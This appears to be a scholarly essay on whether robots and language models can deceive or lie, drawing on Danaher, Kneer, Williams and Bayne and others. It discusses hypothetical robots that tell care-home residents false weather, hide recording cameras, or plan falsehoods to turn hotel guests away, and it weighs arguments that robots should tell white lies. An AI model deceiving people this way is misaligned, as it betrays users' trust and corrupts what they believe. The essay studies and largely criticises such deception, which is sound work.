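External state deception is deception about the world outside the robot. For example, the care home is short of staff, so the robot tells Edith that it is raining to keep her from asking for a walk. Danaher thinks this kind of deception raises few new philosophical problems, because a robot should meet the same standard as a person who said the same thing.

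In superficial state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. For example, when Edith returns from two days in hospital, the robot lowers its head and says it missed her, although it feels nothing.

In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity it has. For example, it turns its eyes away while Edith undresses, but a camera in its chest keeps recording. Danaher takes the detail of the averted eyes from earlier work by the lawyer Margot Kaminski and others. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a robot that closes its eyes but watches through cameras elsewhere on its body.

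Critics often group the last two together as "dishonest anthropomorphism", the misleading use of humanlike features. Danaher separates them because either can occur alone. For example, a robot with painted eyes appears to see but cannot, while a robot with working eyes may also have a camera that nobody knows about. Rosero (2024) found that people approve of the three kinds to different degrees and attribute hidden state deception more to the designers than to the robot.

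### When a robot says it missed someone

Danaher argues that most of what people call superficial state deception is not deception. He bases this on a view he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that outward behaviour is the best evidence of another being's feelings when we decide how to treat it. If a robot consistently behaves as if it cares about Edith, she is justified in believing that it does.

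Danaher begins by pointing out that he knows he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can judge only by what he says and does. He then considers evidence that might outweigh behaviour, such as what a being is made of or whether it has a brain. Some people with far less brain tissue than usual behave much like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings for that reason. He asks us to imagine someone with no brain tissue who still acts normally, and doubts that we would dismiss that person's feelings either. He argues that when we are unsure whether we owe a being moral consideration, we should err on the side of including it.

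This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher takes no position on whether a feeling is anything more than behaviour. He also requires the behaviour to be complete, so painted eyes don't show that a robot can see. The robot should be able to describe Edith's cardigan and follow her round the room. The behaviour must also be consistent, so a robot that says it missed Edith and then works against her interests may be a false friend.

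The premise about other people is true, but it does not carry over easily to robots. Behaviour is evidence of a feeling only if it is more likely when the feeling is present than when it is absent. For a behaviour *B* and a feeling *F*, its strength as evidence is the ratio

P(*B* | *F*) / P(*B* | not *F*).

Suppose a human friend would say "I missed you" nine times in ten if she had missed Edith, and three times in ten, out of politeness, if she hadn't. Her words are some evidence that she missed Edith, because she is three times as likely to say them if she did. But if an engineer has programmed the robot to say the same to anyone its camera has not recognised for a day, it will say so whether or not it feels anything, so its words are no evidence that it does.

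More behaviour adds no evidence of feeling if the engineer scripted that too. Ten scripted signs of affection, each with a ratio of 1, still have a combined ratio of 1, however complete and consistent they look. A robot that runs on a language model has no such script, but it learned to talk about missing people from text by people who did miss each other. It might well say it missed someone without feeling it, so its fluency is weaker evidence of feeling than the same fluency in a person.

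Danaher's point about the brain shows that people can manage with much less tissue than anyone expected, but not that knowing how a behaviour comes about is irrelevant. His own treatment of hidden cameras allows evidence about what is inside the robot to change how we interpret its behaviour. He could reply that anyone can find a camera, but not a feeling, by opening the robot's chest. But an engineer can find the line of code that makes the robot say it missed Edith, and that line explains her robot's behaviour without reference to affection.

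The appeal to caution supports treating the robot decently in case it has feelings, but doesn't give Edith a reason to believe that it does. That belief could harm her if she began turning down her daughter's visits to keep the robot company.

Part of Danaher's argument still holds. A robot's smile is not deceptive just because a robot produced it, and someone can respond warmly to a smile without believing anything false. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that even infants treat faces and lifelike movement as signs of a social being. Such an automatic reaction may persist even in people who know exactly how the robot works, so Edith's smiling back does not show that she has been fooled.

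### Hidden cameras and betrayal

Danaher judges hidden state deception much more harshly, regarding it as a form of betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. Thin relations, such as that between a buyer and a seller, have a limited purpose and a few basic rules. Thick relations, such as friendship and family, carry duties of loyalty and depend on a shared history and a sense of belonging, which Margalit calls "glue". Betrayal dissolves this glue by giving the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what the relation meant. It typically involves a third party, such as the lover in an affair.

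Danaher argues that some robots belong in thick relations with people. Companies market these robots as companions, and they share people's daily lives, react to them and laugh with them. He would not say this of a robot that makes coffee in a shop. If Edith's robot has listened to her stories for a year while its chest camera sent footage to a marketing firm, she has lost some privacy and also has reason to rethink the whole year. Danaher thinks this justifies stricter rules than those for an ordinary hidden camera, and he would not let a company easily set them aside by citing some wider benefit.

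He thinks this argument depends on ethical behaviourism, because if every relationship with a robot were fake, we could not easily explain what is special about the harm. That does not follow. A swindler who befriends a widow for her savings betrays her even though he never liked her, and the fake friendship makes the betrayal worse. Edith's trust is real whatever the robot feels, and the company that invited that trust can betray it.

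Danaher also mentions an option that avoids the question of robot friendship. The law already requires some professionals to be loyal to the people they serve, as lawyers must be to their clients, and legislators could extend similar duties to those who make and run robots. He thinks this would cover too few cases, but it looks like the better approach for a care home, because it would protect Edith even if she never grew fond of the robot.

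### Deception that nobody intended

Danaher's definition requires an ulterior end, and other writers require an intention. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, for example, deny that the robot seal Paro deceives anyone, because it can comfort people without anyone intentionally making them believe it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey disagree, and focus on the person who holds the false belief. If the robot's looks and behaviour have convinced Edith that it loves her, they say it has deceived her, even if its designers only wanted to entertain. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) likewise argues that robot deception is best understood by its effects on the recipient.

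Sharkey and Sharkey use an animal example to support the claim that deception doesn't require intent. Birds avoid monarch butterflies as inedible, and they also avoid viceroys, which have similar markings, although no viceroy planned the resemblance. Sharkey and Sharkey also point to baby dolls in dementia care. Manufacturers designed the dolls as toys, but many people with dementia come to believe that theirs is a real baby, and some give up their own bed for it.

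These examples show that "deception", in ordinary use, does not always require intent. But the definition is now very broad. Sharkey and Sharkey agree with the philosopher Sissela Bok that a speaker who passes on a falsehood in good faith may still cause deception, so the robot with the outdated menu would have deceived Edith about the fish.

The butterfly suggests a narrower test, by which a robot's signal could count as deceptive when the false belief it causes helps explain why the signal is there. The butterfly's markings persist because they mislead birds, while the wrong menu lasts only until somebody notices the mistake. Suppose the manufacturer tries five voices and keeps the one that makes residents talk longest. Nobody at the company set out to convince Edith that the robot is fond of her, but if residents talk longest to that voice because they think the robot is fond of them,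 that belief is why the robot has the voice. By the same test, the toymaker has deceived nobody, but a care home that hands out dolls because residents mistake them for babies is relying on deception, whether or not it is justified in doing so.

The word "deliberate" therefore covers fewer cases than it seems to. A robot deceives deliberately if it chooses what to say because it expects Edith to believe something false, which requires it to represent what she will think. A designer deceives deliberately if she gives the robot a trembling voice so that residents will think it is sad. In the case of the five voices, neither the robot nor any designer deceived anyone deliberately. A manufacturer could truthfully promise that its robot never deliberately deceives anyone, even if the robot leads half the residents to believe that it loves them.

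Sharkey and Sharkey don't hold robots responsible for deception, because people program them or set up the conditions in which they learn. They borrow Andreas Matthias's idea of deception that is "foreseen but not intended", and argue that developers and sellers bear some responsibility for harmful deception they should have foreseen. A company also finds it harder to plead innocence once care homes have reported that residents are worrying about the robot's feelings. If it then changes nothing, it has chosen to let residents keep believing that the robot has feelings.

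### How people with dementia respond to robots

Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, looked for evidence of deception in 26 studies with 558 participants and 21 robots. They sorted the robots' design cues into four groups. The first group resembled signs of life, such as a heartbeat or a slight sway like breathing. The second suggested social intentions, as when a robot cat rolled over to invite play. The third imitated familiar beings, through meowing or a childlike gesture. The fourth, which included hard plastic and clumsy movement, showed that the robot was a machine.

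The participants' responses fell into six patterns:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributing biological traits | People thought a switched-off robot might be sick |
| Attributing age or gender | One person guessed that the humanoid Pepper was eleven or twelve |
| Attributing a mind | A man took Paro's gaze and cooing to mean that it liked him |
| Giving the robot a social role | Three women adopted a robot cat on the same day, each believing it was hers |
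| Showing empathy and care | Some became upset when they could not give a meowing cat what it seemed to want |
| Shifting between views of what it is | One person called Paro a friendly seal and then pointed out its batteries |

Wang and colleagues could not say how much of this was deception. People without dementia also give robots names, ages and moods, and many do so knowing that the robot isn't alive. One resident pitied a robot cat for its "two broken legs" and added that it was a good job it wasn't real. Existing definitions did not help to distinguish such play from a belief that the cat was alive, because they leave out whether the person is aware of pretending. The studies mostly reported what carers and researchers saw, and seldom what participants thought.

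The review also could not establish which cues mislead people. Only seven studies described how staff introduced the robot. Staff called it a robot in four, left its nature open in two, and treated it like a human baby in one. None reported explaining afterwards what it was.

Wang and colleagues propose a definition based on two kinds of thinking. In fast, automatic thinking, a person responds to a purr as if there were a cat, and slower, reflective thinking can correct that impression. They suggest that a person is deceived when the correction does not happen, and that in dementia this can vary from day to day. The proposal rightly emphasises awareness, but awareness is no easier to observe than belief. A carer would have to ask residents on different days, and some could not answer.

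The review also exposes a gap in ethical behaviourism. Danaher would have Edith judge the robot by a complete and consistent range of behaviour, but some of these participants changed their minds when a robot merely moved. Many of the beliefs were also about the robots' bodies rather than their feelings. People asked what a robot ate and whether a robot cat needed to go out, and robots have no such needs, whatever one thinks about robot affection.

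### Four levels of claimed humanlikeness

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) grade systems by which of three traits they present themselves as having. The first is humanlikeness, conveyed through looks or manner. The second is agency, meaning the pursuit of goals of their own. The third is selfhood, meaning existence as a lasting individual with emotions. Each level builds on the one before.

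| Level | What the robot claims | What Edith's robot might do | Uses that Babel and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | Bring drinks as a silent trolley | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness | Have a face, and say that it is just a robot | Most applications |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency | Say "I know you can finish that glass" and never mention being a machine | Exercise coaches, educational tools for children |
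| 3: explicit | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | Say that it will be upset if she skips her tablets | Rare cases, such as stopping a suicide |

What a robot says can change its level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, then drops to Level 1 if it adds that it is a robot and cannot really love anything. Babel and colleagues also classify an experiment in which a small humanoid tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. They place the robot around Level 1 when it cited its computer vision system and close to Level 3 when it said that using its guess would make it happy. The appeal to its happiness worked significantly better.

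The framework is inconsistent about intention. Babel and colleagues define deception as deliberate, yet they include humanlike design that misleads people unintentionally. They also count Level 1 as deception even though the robot openly says what it is, which fits poorly with any definition that excludes open pretence.

The levels are still useful for grading the false impressions that Danaher calls superficial, but they do not measure other kinds of deception. The silent trolley at Level 0 could have a hidden camera, and a Level 1 robot could tell Edith that it is raining when it is not. The levels also describe what a robot claims rather than what people believe, so two robots at the same level can mislead people to very different degrees.

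Babel and colleagues want the user or a guardian to consent at every level, after a conversation about the robot's aims, methods and risks. Edith's daughter could agree to a Level 1 robot on Edith's behalf. But the reminders that keep it at Level 1 work only while Edith remembers them. If she forgets them within minutes, she may be no better informed than with a Level 2 robot.

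## Can a robot lie?

Lying is narrower than deception. A robot can deceive someone with averted eyes or a hidden camera, but to lie it has to state something. On the usual account, a liar asserts something, believes it is false and intends to deceive the hearer. Asserting something means presenting it as true. A man who says "the manager is out" only to test a microphone asserts nothing, so he isn't lying even if he knows the manager is in.

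Some accounts add that the statement must actually be false. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) describes an experiment in which Coleman and Kay varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive, using all eight combinations. The speaker's belief was the best predictor of whether people called the statement a lie, and actual falsity was the weakest.

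### Accidental truths, bald-faced lies and questions

Suppose a receptionist thinks the manager is upstairs and tells a guest that she is out. Unknown to him, she has left to run errands. Some philosophers would say he hasn't lied because his statement is true, while others would say he has because he thought it was false. In Coleman and Kay's experiment, 70% of participants called an accidentally true statement of this kind a lie. Kneer reports that most later findings for English-speaking adults agree, although one study supports the opposite view. Counting accidental truths as lies makes sense when judging the speaker, since the manager's errand didn't affect what the receptionist chose to say. It also makes sense for an engineer who wants to know whether a robot's software is honest.

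Now suppose the guest can see the manager through a glass door, and the receptionist knows it. If he still says she is out, he is telling a bald-faced lie, one he cannot expect anyone to believe. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that lying does not require an intention to deceive, while others deny that such statements are lies. According to Kneer, most people in experiments call them lies but also say that the speaker intended to deceive. Ordinary usage therefore gives little support to defining lying without an intention to deceive.

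The receptionist could also ask, "Would you like to leave a message for when the manager gets back?" Asking this takes for granted that the manager is away. The philosopher Andreas Stokke holds that a speaker lies only by saying something she believes is false and proposing that both sides accept it. In his view, a speaker who asks a question can mislead but cannot lie, because she does not say what she takes for granted.

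Stokke's definition preserves the distinction between lying and misleading, which most philosophers of lying accept. In a standard example, a dying woman asks her doctor about her son, who was well yesterday but has since died in an accident. The doctor lies by saying "Your son is fine", but misleads the woman with a true statement by saying "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine".

*Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which ordinary speakers, contrary to Stokke, called a question a lie if it took for granted something the speaker believed false and wanted to convey. They did so even when they could choose "misleading" or "deceiving" instead. Participants classed clear cases of misleading differently, so they were not using "lie" for every kind of deception. They judged direct statements of the same falsehood to be lies only slightly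 more strongly.

A rule against stating falsehoods would not be enough to make a robot honest, because the robot could still ask about the message and the guest would leave with the same false belief.

### Three robots that say the manager is out

Imagine three hotels, each with a robot at the reception desk. In each hotel, the manager is in her office and does not want visitors. When a guest asks for her, the robot replies, "The manager is out."

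One robot plays a recording saying that the manager is away whenever its microphone picks up the word "manager". The robot does not lie, because it has no information about where she is and would play the same words if she were standing at the desk. If the manager made the recording to turn guests away while she is in, she lies to them through the robot, much as she could with a false sign on her door. If she made it before a holiday and forgot to switch it off when she returned, the message is out of date, but nobody has lied.

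Another robot chooses its words using a model of the guest's beliefs. Its goal is to keep people from disturbing the manager, who is in her office according to its records. For each of several possible replies, it predicts what the guest will believe and do. It might estimate, to use invented numbers, a 60% chance that he knocks on her door if it says she is in, 15% if it says she is busy until four, and 2% if it says she is out. It tells him she is out because he will probably believe it.

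This robot deceives the guest deliberately, in the sense that it chooses a sentence because that sentence will cause a false belief. Whether it lies depends on whether its records and predictions count as beliefs and intentions, and on whether it asserts anything. Its engineer has not lied to the guest, because she supplied the goal and the method and may never have heard of this hotel. She should still have foreseen that a robot with this goal and no rule about honesty would say false things.

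The remaining robot runs on a language model, and the manager has given it written instructions. If she told it to say that she is out, she is lying through it, as with the recording. If she told it only that nobody may disturb her, the robot has no information about where she is and has made up a plausible excuse. The hardest case is when the instructions read, "I am in my office until four. Do not let anyone disturb me." The model then has the correct information but produces a sentence that contradicts it. The manager has not lied, because she did not ask for a falsehood. Whether the robot has lied depends partly on how the model came to produce the sentence, which an observer cannot determine from the sentence alone.

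### Are functional beliefs and intentions enough?

Kneer argues that nothing obvious prevents a machine from meeting the conditions for lying. It can hold information about the world, represent a particular claim as true or false, and have goals. He allows that "believes" and "wants" may be too rich as descriptions of these states, but he thinks the states could still function as lying requires.

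The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" offers a way to decide when such words are appropriate. A person who takes this stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for the planning robot. If the guest has just seen the manager through the glass door, a person taking the stance would predict that the robot will try a different excuse, because the guest would not believe the usual one. The same prediction fails for the recording robot, which will say that she is out anyway.

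Successful prediction does not prove that the planning robot literally believes anything, but its engineer can also inspect the program. She will find a record of the manager's location and a forecast of what the guest will think, and she can check that both influenced the choice of words. Inspecting the robot that told Edith it had missed her counted against the feeling, because the code explained the words without any reference to affection. The planning robot's code, however, explains its words by referring to what is true and what the guest will believe.

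A sceptic can reply that the record means something only to the engineer, who labelled it "manager". *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues similarly that the text language models produce has no meaning, even though it is fluent and informative. If so, a language model cannot say anything false, let alone lie.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's words can refer to things without the model having a body, and that a body isn't enough to make them refer, even one with a camera that can see the manager. In their view, reference depends on whether the model's learning history gave it internal states that track the world. For instance, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to keep track of the board because doing so improves its predictions.

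In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) answer the sceptic by pointing out that understanding can be partial. A blind person can partly understand "red" from how the word relates to other words. Partial understanding also seems enough for a robot at the reception desk to lie about the manager. The robot needs to connect "out" with the guest's not finding her in her office, but it does not need to understand hotel management fully. The planning robot makes this connection when it predicts what the guest will do.

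### Can a machine answer for its words?

Even a machine with beliefs and intentions might not be able to assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that assertion is a social practice with rules, and that only speakers who can be sanctioned for breaking the rules can take part. They also require a speaker's outputs to have the function of describing the world. Language models trained only to predict text fail that requirement. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think these models still cannot be sanctioned.

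Williams and Bayne set out the three parts of this idea. The people who deal with the speaker must keep track of how credible it is, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last part with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but it has no interests that a bad reputation could damage. They think a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something, to have such interests, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots have them.

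This account explains why a guest may feel foolish scolding a reception robot. The planning robot is a harder case than the thermometer, however, because its task depends on people believing it. If guests learned to ignore it, more of them would knock on the manager's door and it would fail at its task. Whether that would be bad for the robot itself depends on whether having a goal is enough for having an interest. Butlin and Viebahn's remarks on consciousness and caring suggest that they would not consider a goal alone enough.

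Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, unlike the thermometer, chatbots switch between apparently different uses of language, such as warning, asking and telling a story. Third, also unlike the thermometer, they can defend a claim, explain it, or withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong. But chatbots lack a full understanding of their words and have at most something like beliefs and intentions. In the studies available to Williams and Bayne, models were also unreliable at reasoning about other minds.

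Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", and compare them with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires and has others only in part, so it would be arbitrary to say either that she asserts or that she doesn't. Green and Michel, whom they quote, object that asserting is all or nothing, like promising or betting. This objection is weaker for children, who become full speakers gradually.

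The middle position describes language models well, but it has the awkward implication that the robot may have only partly lied to the guest if it only partly asserted that the manager was out. The guest may reasonably care more about whether he can believe the robot next time and who will put things right.

### The hotel as the speaker

Perhaps the hotel is speaking and the robot only delivers its words. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Philip Nickel, who compares artificial speech to what an eight-year-old girl says when her father sends her to buy flour. She says the words at the shop, but her father is making the request.

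Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot composes its answers without anyone's involvement, so it is often unclear whose mouthpiece it is. They accept that this is clearer when an organisation uses a system to speak for it and endorses what it produces, as when a police department's AI issues traffic fines. A hotel that puts a robot at its reception desk is in much the same position, so the objection has less force there.

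Their other objection, which comes from Butlin and Viebahn, is harder to answer. A mouthpiece might just pass on someone's words, like a person reading a script aloud. The recording robot does this, but the language-model robot composes a sentence that nobody at the hotel has seen. Or the mouthpiece might decide for itself how to represent the hotel's views, as a human spokesperson does. But a spokesperson needs the same understanding and intentions as any other speaker, so this version assumes that the robot has the abilities in dispute.

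*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies also leaves a gap in responsibility. A speaker owes something to the particular person she addresses, and a distant company does not easily take her place. The paper concludes that either these machines do not really speak or people must broaden their idea of responsibility. A hotel seems better able to fill this gap than most companies, because the guest knows the desk belongs to the hotel. He can ask the hotel to apologise and tell him when the manager is free.

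But the hotel can be responsible for a false statement without having lied. Lying requires a single speaker to make the statement, believe it false and intend to deceive. The manager meets all three conditions when she sets up the recording to turn guests away. With the planning robot, the hotel arguably makes the statement, but only the machine contains the record that contradicts it and the plan to mislead the guest. The guest has been deliberately deceived, but on this account nobody has lied to him.

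A hotel could exploit this excuse by choosing a robot that tells useful falsehoods and never asking how it does so. The excuse weakens once the manager knows what the robot says. If she reads its conversations, sees that it tells guests she is out, and keeps it because she likes the quiet afternoons, she is using the statement much as she would use a recording.

Fintan Mallory's "fictionalist" account holds that people play a game of make-believe with chatbots, so there is no need to identify a real speaker. Williams and Bayne object that this treats a chatbot as no closer to a real speaker than a calculator, only as a better prop. The account also fits the reception desk case poorly, because the guest who turns round and leaves is not pretending that the manager is out.

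### Indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit is another way to describe the language-model robot. Unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts but does misrepresent what he is up to.

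Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes their distinction between two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's motives. The soft kind is easier to apply to a machine because it requires no intentions.

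*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the indifference to training. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce answers that score well. According to the paper, this rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone rather than truth. On this account, a smooth excuse satisfies people, so the reception robot says that the manager is out.

The risk in this argument is real but overstated. Raters usually mark an answer down when they notice a mistake, so training rewards truth to some extent where raters can check it. Butlin and Viebahn's point about models trained for correctness also counts against the claim that every language model is indifferent to truth by design. A model could be careful about facts that raters can look up, such as capital cities, but not about whether a hotel manager is in.

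*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, argues that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one. The moral point is important because people blame Frankfurt's bullshitter for not caring about the truth when he could have. If a language model cannot care, it is in the same position as the recording robot. Calling it indifferent is then a useful way to warn the guest, but it does not blame the machine.

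"Indifferent" also describes the planning robot poorly, because the robot uses its record of where the manager is to work out what to tell people. If a courier arrives with a parcel that she has asked to sign for, the robot sends him up to her office. It tells the courier and the guest different things because it has a different goal for each, but it relies on the same correct information for both.

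### Kneer's experiment with the receptionist

Kneer tested whether people apply the word "lie" to robots. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and analysed the answers of 333, after excluding those who failed an attention or comprehension check, answered too quickly or were not native English speakers.

Each participant read one of four versions of a scene in a London hotel. The receptionist, Ken, is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. He thinks the manager, Mary, is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her, and he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. She is in her office in two of the versions, but in the other two she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement is accidentally true.

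Participants said whether Ken had lied, whether he had intended to deceive the guest and whether he had actually done so. Kneer reports the percentages for lying, and the other percentages below are calculated from his regression coefficients.

| Ken and his statement | Lied | Intended to deceive | Actually deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, false | 92% | 83% | 98% |
| Robot, false | 92% | 85% | 97% |
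| Human, accidentally true | 75% | 97% | 16% |
| Robot, accidentally true | 64% | 78% | 18% |

When the statement was false, people judged the human and the robot almost identically. When it was accidentally true, most still said Ken had lied, though few thought he had deceived anyone.

The gap between 75% and 64% was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read the accidentally true versions, too few to rule out a difference. If they were split evenly between human and robot, the data are compatible with anything from a gap of about 26 points to a slight difference in the other direction. The gap in intention was significant, at 97% for the human and 78% for the robot. Kneer's conclusion that people ascribe deceptive intentions equally to robots and humans therefore fits the false statements better than the accidentally true ones.

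Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7. They blamed him less when his statement turned out to be true, but their ratings of the human and the robot did not differ reliably. Kneer worries that people who blame a robot may blame the humans behind it too little, and cites his own work with Stuart in which this happened. Bryson feared the same problem when she objected to describing machines as ethical decision-makers. The receptionist study cannot test this, because participants were not asked how much blame Mary, the hotel or the manufacturer deserved.

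The wording of the scene also limits the result. In both the human and robot versions, Ken "knows" Mary's habits and "thinks" she is in her office. Participants therefore did not have to decide whether a robot can believe anything and had to infer only Ken's intention. In a fairer test, participants would read that the hotel's database lists Mary as in her office and that the robot's program selected the reply.

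In another study, Kneer and Stuart gave people the option of saying that an artificial agent had "knowledge" only in a metaphorical sense, and most chose the literal description. But people do not always attribute mental states to machines. Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people who accepted a robot's painting as art still denied that the robot had wanted to make a painting.

Kneer argues that people's ordinary ideas about the mind determine how they treat robots, whatever philosophers decide. That is a good reason to study those ideas, especially if hotel guests will get angry with a robot instead of complaining to the hotel. But the way people talk about robots does not settle what robots are capable of, just as saying that a phone battery has died does not settle whether it was ever alive. Kneer calls for replications with different scenes and with physical robots that deceive people in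 a laboratory.

### Looking for beliefs inside a language model

Better evidence would come from comparing a model's statements with what its internal states indicate. A false statement is a mistake if the model lacks the right information, but it is closer to a lie if the model has that information.

*Machine Bullshit* introduced a "Bullshit Index", a measure of how indifferent a model is to truth. Training on human ratings was associated with greater indifference and with more frequent and more harmful paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. If the index is sound, the greater indifference is evidence against lying, because a liar's words depend on what he takes to be true. Testing for false statements is also not enough, because it would miss paltering.

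Indifference is hard to measure. Suppose the manager is in on half of all afternoons, and a robot always tells guests that she is out. Its answers do not vary with her whereabouts, so a test that looked only for such variation would class the robot as indifferent. Yet the robot could have a correct record of where she is every afternoon, and be telling the truth when she is out and lying when she is in. The courier's visit would distinguish this robot from an indifferent one, which would have no reason to send him to the right place.

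Williams and Bayne describe experiments in which Marks and Tegmark (2024) looked directly at the internal activity of two LLaMA models. Inside a language model, each piece of text produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Marks and Tegmark found directions in this space that separated true statements from false ones. When they shifted the numbers along such a direction, the models began to treat false statements as true. Shifting the numbers the other way made the models treat true statements as false, so the models were using this information and not just storing it.

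These results come from models that developers have since replaced, and not everyone takes such findings as evidence of belief. A direction might track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people write a sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein, who have urged caution about earlier studies, propose four criteria for belief, which a model can meet to different degrees. Williams and Bayne think current evidence makes it likely that the models behind advanced chatbots have somewhat belief-like states.

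Such a state would help establish only one of the conditions for lying. If the reception robot's internal activity marked "the manager is out" as false while the robot was saying it, this would be evidence that the robot had something like a contrary belief. It would not show why the robot said it, since the model might be reciting a common excuse or continuing what it treats as a scene about a loyal receptionist.

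Evidence about intentions is more limited. Williams and Bayne cite work by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states that seem to represent a task, such as translating a word or naming its opposite. By changing these states, the researchers could start or interrupt the task. Intentions guide action in a similar way, but naming a word's opposite does not involve anyone else's beliefs.

To test whether the robot intends to deceive the guest, researchers would have to change only what it thinks he knows. They could tell it that he has just seen the manager through the glass door. A robot reciting an excuse would probably still say that she is out. If the robot dropped the excuse only when he would not believe it, and changing its internal estimate of his beliefs had the same effect, then getting him to believe something false would be part of its reason for speaking.

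## Is it ever right for a robot to deceive someone?

The reception robot's lie helps the manager but makes the guest miss his meeting. Other lies spare the listener or protect someone else, and some researchers think robots will have to tell such lies to live and work among people.

### From recognising lies to telling them

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, argued for deceptive robots in their 2017 chapter "White Lies on Silver Tongues". Part of their case concerns robots that people lie to. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, they describe a used-car salesman who says that a car's wheels are in great condition. He may be lying, bullshitting, or paltering by using a true statement about the wheels to distract from a worn engine. A robot advising the buyer should suggest a different next question in each case, and it would miss the worn engine if it only checked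 whether the salesman's statement was true.

Bridewell and Isaac argue that such a robot needs a theory of mind to represent the salesman as believing one thing and wanting the buyer to believe another. It also needs to represent "standing norms", the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. They treat these norms as a ranked set of goals, and a normal remark as one that satisfies as many of them as possible. The robot must also represent ulterior motives, which are goals that a speaker ranks above the norms, such as selling the car. It can infer these motives only from what it knows about the speaker. Suppose Alistair tells Will that he is a great singer, and the judges of a talent show then laugh at Will. Either Alistair can't tell good singing from bad or he was being kind. If he otherwise has good taste in music, kindness is the better explanation.

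This part of the argument is convincing. Briggs reached a similar conclusion from his example of the operator and the tower of cans.

Bridewell and Isaac also want robots to be able to deceive. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, they point out that people mislead each other all the time for good reasons. Someone pretends to like a colleague's haircut or to care about a sports team, and this makes the office friendlier. Isaac thinks that people would see robots that told such lies as more like themselves, which would help humans and robots work together.

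However, a robot can understand deception without practising it, as a fraud investigator does. In Bridewell and Isaac's terms, a robot could represent other people's ulterior motives while ranking truthfulness above every goal of its own. The two abilities are still closely related, because a robot that detects lies has to make much the same predictions as the planning robot at the reception desk, which chose its words by predicting what the guest would believe. A robot that understands deception well could therefore also practise it, but whether it should depends on what the deception would achieve.

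In the office examples, deception would achieve little that honesty could not. Isaac says small talk is valuable because of the interest people show in each other, and a robot can ask about a haircut without claiming to like it. Bridewell mentions the "Scotty Principle", named after a character in *Star Trek*, which is to multiply the expected time for a complex task by three. This leaves a margin for delays and makes the worker look efficient. Suppose a robot expects to need 20 minutes and tells its supervisor an hour. Once she notices the habit, she will divide its estimates by three and the margin will disappear. If it says "probably 20 minutes, but allow an hour", she gets the same margin and can keep believing its estimates.

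White lies also have drawbacks. In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Henrik Skaug Sætra gives the example of a man who tells his partner that her outfit looks good whatever he thinks. She probably knows he does this, so she can no longer rely on his opinion of her outfits. A robot that people rely on for information would lose more of its value through this habit than a friend would.

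Isaac gives an example that is harder to answer, in which a murderer demands that a robot tell him where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie can only stay silent, but one that can could save the victim's life by sending the murderer the wrong way. Isaac adds that Asimov's First Law might require the lie.

If the robot knows all this, it is hard to argue against lying, so an absolute ban on deception looks too strict. But the lie protects a third person at the expense of the man who hears it, so the case does not support white lies told for the hearer's own good. The robot also has to know whether the visitor or the person he is looking for is dangerous. A violent husband could tell the household robot that his wife's brother wants to kill her, and the robot would send her brother away when he came to help. A simpler policy is for the robot never to tell visitors where anyone is.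 Since everyone would get the same answer, the murderer would learn nothing. The victim would be less safe than if the robot misdirected the murderer, but nobody could use the policy to make the robot lie to her rescuers.

When Gizmodo asked whether people should be alarmed by machines that deliberately give them false beliefs, Bridewell replied that nobody is forced to believe a robot, because people judge a claim by its source and content. Some people have lost the ability to do this. Even people who judge claims this way at a car lot do it less in ordinary conversation, where, according to a theory that Sætra cites, people tend to believe each other unless they have a good reason not to.

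### The husband who will be home soon

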